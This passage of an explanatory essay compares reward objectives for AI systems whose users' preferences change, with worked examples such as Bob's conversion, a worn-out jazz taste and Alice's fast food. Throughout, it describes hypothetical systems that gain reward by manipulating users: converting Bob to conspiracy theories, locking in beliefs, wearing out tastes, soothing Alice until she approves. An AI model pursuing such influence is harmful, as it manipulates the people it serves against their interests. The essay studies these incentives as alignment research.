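| Privileged | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

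Real-time reward is appealing because the person at each moment is the one living through it, but it can favor changing that person. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 from Bob, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Over two steps, converting him would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20, so the system would leave him alone. With discounting and no fixed end, converting him earns more than doing nothing if γ is above 0.55.

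A short horizon is no general cure, because it also hides delayed costs such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes.

Real-time reward can even favour something that no version of the person wants. Suppose someone rates inaction at 5 and interference at 0, but interference turns them into a person who rates inaction at 25 and interference at 20. Both versions prefer inaction. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while interfering for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, only because the changed person gives higher ratings.

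Final reward gives the system an even stronger incentive to influence Bob. Once converted, he rates every step at 100, including the one that converted him, so influencing him increases the reward even if there is only one step.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out normal. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one and converts him again if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would still be a believer and would ask for the same thing again. Initial reward doesn't rule out influence either. The system pushes Derek to write because he values writing at the start, and keeps him at it even after he comes to hate it.

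ParetoUD is short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction. From those policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. When the versions disagree more deeply, inaction may be the only policy that qualifies.

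Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider this too conservative, because people's preferences change through interaction anyway. They propose that the system maximise its estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change the person. One limit is on conflict between short-term wants and long-term values. Another requires that the person, judging by their preferences at the end, not reject what happened. The contented Alice would meet that requirement, so it has the same weakness as final reward, and a separate limit on manipulation would have to protect her. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and designers would still have to choose how strict to make each limit.

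Developers already choose among these objectives, usually without saying so. Carroll and colleagues liken training a recommender on clicks over many steps to optimising real-time reward. They liken standard training on human ratings of a language model's answers to optimising final reward if each token counts as a step, or myopic reward if each answer does. Learning a user's preferences once and then optimising long conversations for those preferences resembles optimising initial reward. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can work out θ from what it observes.

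### A recommender that wears out a taste

Suppose a music service can play a jazz fan some jazz each week, which keeps the taste alive, or play it nonstop, which wears the taste out for the next few months. Afterwards, the listener is happy with a bland background playlist. These are invented ratings per week:

| Music | Rating by the fan | Rating by the worn-out listener |
|---|---|---|
| Some jazz | 8 | 2 |
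| Nonstop jazz | 10 | 0 |
| Background playlist | 1 | 9 |

Over 12 weeks, the service can satisfy the listener's taste for jazz by playing some every week, or it can wear out that taste with one week of nonstop jazz and then play the background playlist for the other 11 weeks.

| Objective | Serve the taste | Wear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 96 | 10 + 11 × 9 = 109 |
| Final | 96 | 0 + 11 × 9 = 99 |
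| Initial | 96 | 10 + 11 × 1 = 21 |

Real-time reward and final reward both favour the plan that wears out the listener's taste. Discounting the real-time reward doesn't change this, because that plan scores higher every week. ParetoUD would reject both plans if either version of the listener valued doing nothing at, say, 6 a week.

The real-time answer may be right, since the listener gives higher ratings throughout. But the comparison holds only if the worn-out listener's 9 means more enjoyment than the fan's 8. If that 9 corresponds to a 7 on the fan's scale, wearing out the taste is worth only 87.

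In a rebounding bandit, an agent has no such incentive, because satiation lowers the reward for one option without raising it for any other. The incentive appears when losing one taste makes the person easier to please with something else. Klassen and colleagues raise a similar worry about whole societies, since less diverse preferences might be easier for an AI system to satisfy.

### Freezing the reward

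A simple remedy is to fix the reward at one moment and ignore all later changes. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, tries this on a person with a long-term reward L and a short-term reward S, such as the pleasure of food or drugs. At time t, the person values the future at

sum over τ ≥ 0 of [γ₁^τ · L(t+τ) + γ₂^τ · S(t+τ)], where γ₂ < γ₁

The person restarts this sum at every step, so they plan for L but choose S whenever it is close. Freezing the weights at t = 0 removes the inconsistency, but Armstrong points out that it also nearly removes S. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.8, a pleasure on day 20 gets only 1.4% of the weight of a long-term gain that day, although the person on day 20 would weight the two equally. The same thing happened to Bob in Pitis's household with two discount factors.

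Armstrong also considers giving both rewards the same discount factor. If both use 0.99, a pleasure 20 days away counts about 70 times as much as before, so long-term plans now aim at pleasures. His third option starts from how people see themselves. Someone who sees their indulgences as a sin might want them gone, while someone who sees them as a quirk might want to keep about as many as they have now. The designer would then choose a consistent reward that leads to the kind of life the person wants.

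In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that freezing "seems like the correct answer by definition". If an agent has to design a new agent now, its current utility function will usually favour a design that pursues that same function.

This argument explains why someone would want to freeze their own values, but it applies equally to the same person at any other time. Alice would freeze her concern for her health on the day she asks for help, but a year later she would freeze her indifference to it. The argument doesn't show whether the earlier or later Alice should design the reward.

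Freezing a person's evaluations also ignores legitimate change, such as a new interest or a lesson from experience. How much this matters depends on whether the designer freezes a rating or a rule for computing it. If a song's rating is fixed at 10, the system will keep playing it long after the listener is sick of it. A rule such as "10 minus a penalty for recent plays" lets the rating fall with repetition and recover later. People can also already want an assistant to respect some of their later changes of mind, and a frozen reward could include that wish.

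Telling legitimate change from other kinds is difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fitted models to people's moral judgements over several sessions. For two groups of participants, the models became simpler and used fewer features of each scenario. The choices alone don't show why. The participants may have stopped considering all the information, in which case an AI system should arguably ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later judgements.

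### Experienced and remembered value

A person's judgement during an experience can differ from their judgement afterwards, even when nobody tries to influence them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad it feels. People can report experienced utility at the time or from memory, and Kahneman and colleagues write that memory errors can lead people to prefer a plainly worse option.

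*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* describes an experiment in which people held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When they chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the longer one. How people remember an experience apparently depends far more on its peak and its end than on its length.

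Habituation can produce the opposite mistake, because the last repetition is often the weakest. Suppose the pizza eater's memory of a meal is the average of its best moment and its last:

| Meal | Experienced total | Remembered value |
|---|---|---|
| One slice | 10 | (10 + 10)/2 = 10 |
| Four slices in a row | 10 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 22 | (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 |

The eater enjoys the four slices more but remembers the single slice more fondly. An agent trained on remembered value would stop after one slice, or save something special for the end. It might also prolong an unpleasant task so that it ends more mildly, as in the cold-water experiment.

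Adding up ratings from each moment avoids these errors but requires assumptions. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with two axioms of Kahneman and colleagues' theory. Roughly, *separability* means that a moment adds the same amount whatever happens in the other moments, and *time neutrality* means that it counts the same whenever it comes. Habituation doesn't break separability if each rating already reflects it. But if someone values a holiday partly because it steadily improved, the sum of its moments leaves out the value of that improvement.

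### Acting in someone's best interests

Another approach draws on the law governing *fiduciaries*, such as lawyers, doctors and trustees, who owe a duty of loyalty and care to the people they act for. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) work out what this duty would require of an AI system whose operator is a fiduciary, though they note that the law is unsettled. Loyalty can mean obeying a person's instructions or serving their best interests. Benthall and Shekman prefer best interests because no one can give complete instructions to a complex system.

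Benthall and Shekman note that people tend to discount hyperbolically, so a single discount factor fitted to their behaviour may be an artefact of the method rather than a value they hold. A fiduciary might therefore learn the reward using one level of patience and give advice using a higher one, as an investment adviser does when nudging a client to think about the long term.

The argument is a good reason to doubt a fitted discount rate, but it doesn't show that a lower rate is right. Changing the rate afterwards can also lead to bad advice if the learned reward is wrong, as in the example of exercise and a late night out. The fiduciary would need evidence besides behaviour, such as the direct measures of well-being that Benthall and Shekman suggest.

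A legal standard could sometimes replace part of this guesswork. Benthall and Shekman imagine a court case against an addictive social network whose lawyers argue that heavy use proves the network serves users' interests. Under a "prudent user rule" based on research into addiction, the court could find it negligent to treat heavy use as proof. The legal duty applies only within a particular role, so it would not entitle a financial adviser's software to manage a client's diet.

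### Bored with something good, used to something harmful

Consider a listener who has tired of songs they love and Alice, who has stopped minding what fast food does to her health. The table shows what each position could lead to:

| Reward follows | Listener tired of good songs | Alice, used to fast food |
|---|---|---|
| The person before, with fixed ratings | Keeps playing the songs | Keeps refusing fast food |
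| The person before, with a rule for boredom | Gives the songs a rest | Keeps refusing fast food |
| The person during | Gives the songs a rest, but may wear out a taste if the replacement is easier to please with | Orders it, and may encourage the habit |
| The person after | Chooses what makes a good memory | Soothes her until she approves |
| Their best interests | Lets the listener decide | Advises against it |

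A reward that follows the person's evaluations during the experience works fairly well for the songs but badly for the fast food. Fixed earlier ratings work fairly well for the fast food but badly for the songs.

Ratings alone may not show which kind of case the system faces. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but is glad of the nudges once she is exercising. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, −100 before and 100 after. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the ratings can do both.

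Facts outside the ratings can distinguish the songs from the fast food. Boredom reduces the benefit of the songs, because the point was to enjoy them, but the damage to Alice's health continues after she stops worrying. A designer could therefore let the reward follow ratings of enjoyment as they fall and recover, but score the harm by its effects, such as her blood pressure, instead of by how much she complains. This wouldn't be appropriate for every nuisance. If the only harm of a humming fridge is that it annoys someone, getting used to it solves the problem.

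That still leaves open how much Alice's health should count against her enjoyment of food, and she may reasonably change her mind about it. She could say in advance which changes of mind the assistant should respect. For example, it might follow a new request she makes after seeing her latest test results, but not one she makes right after it has reassured her.
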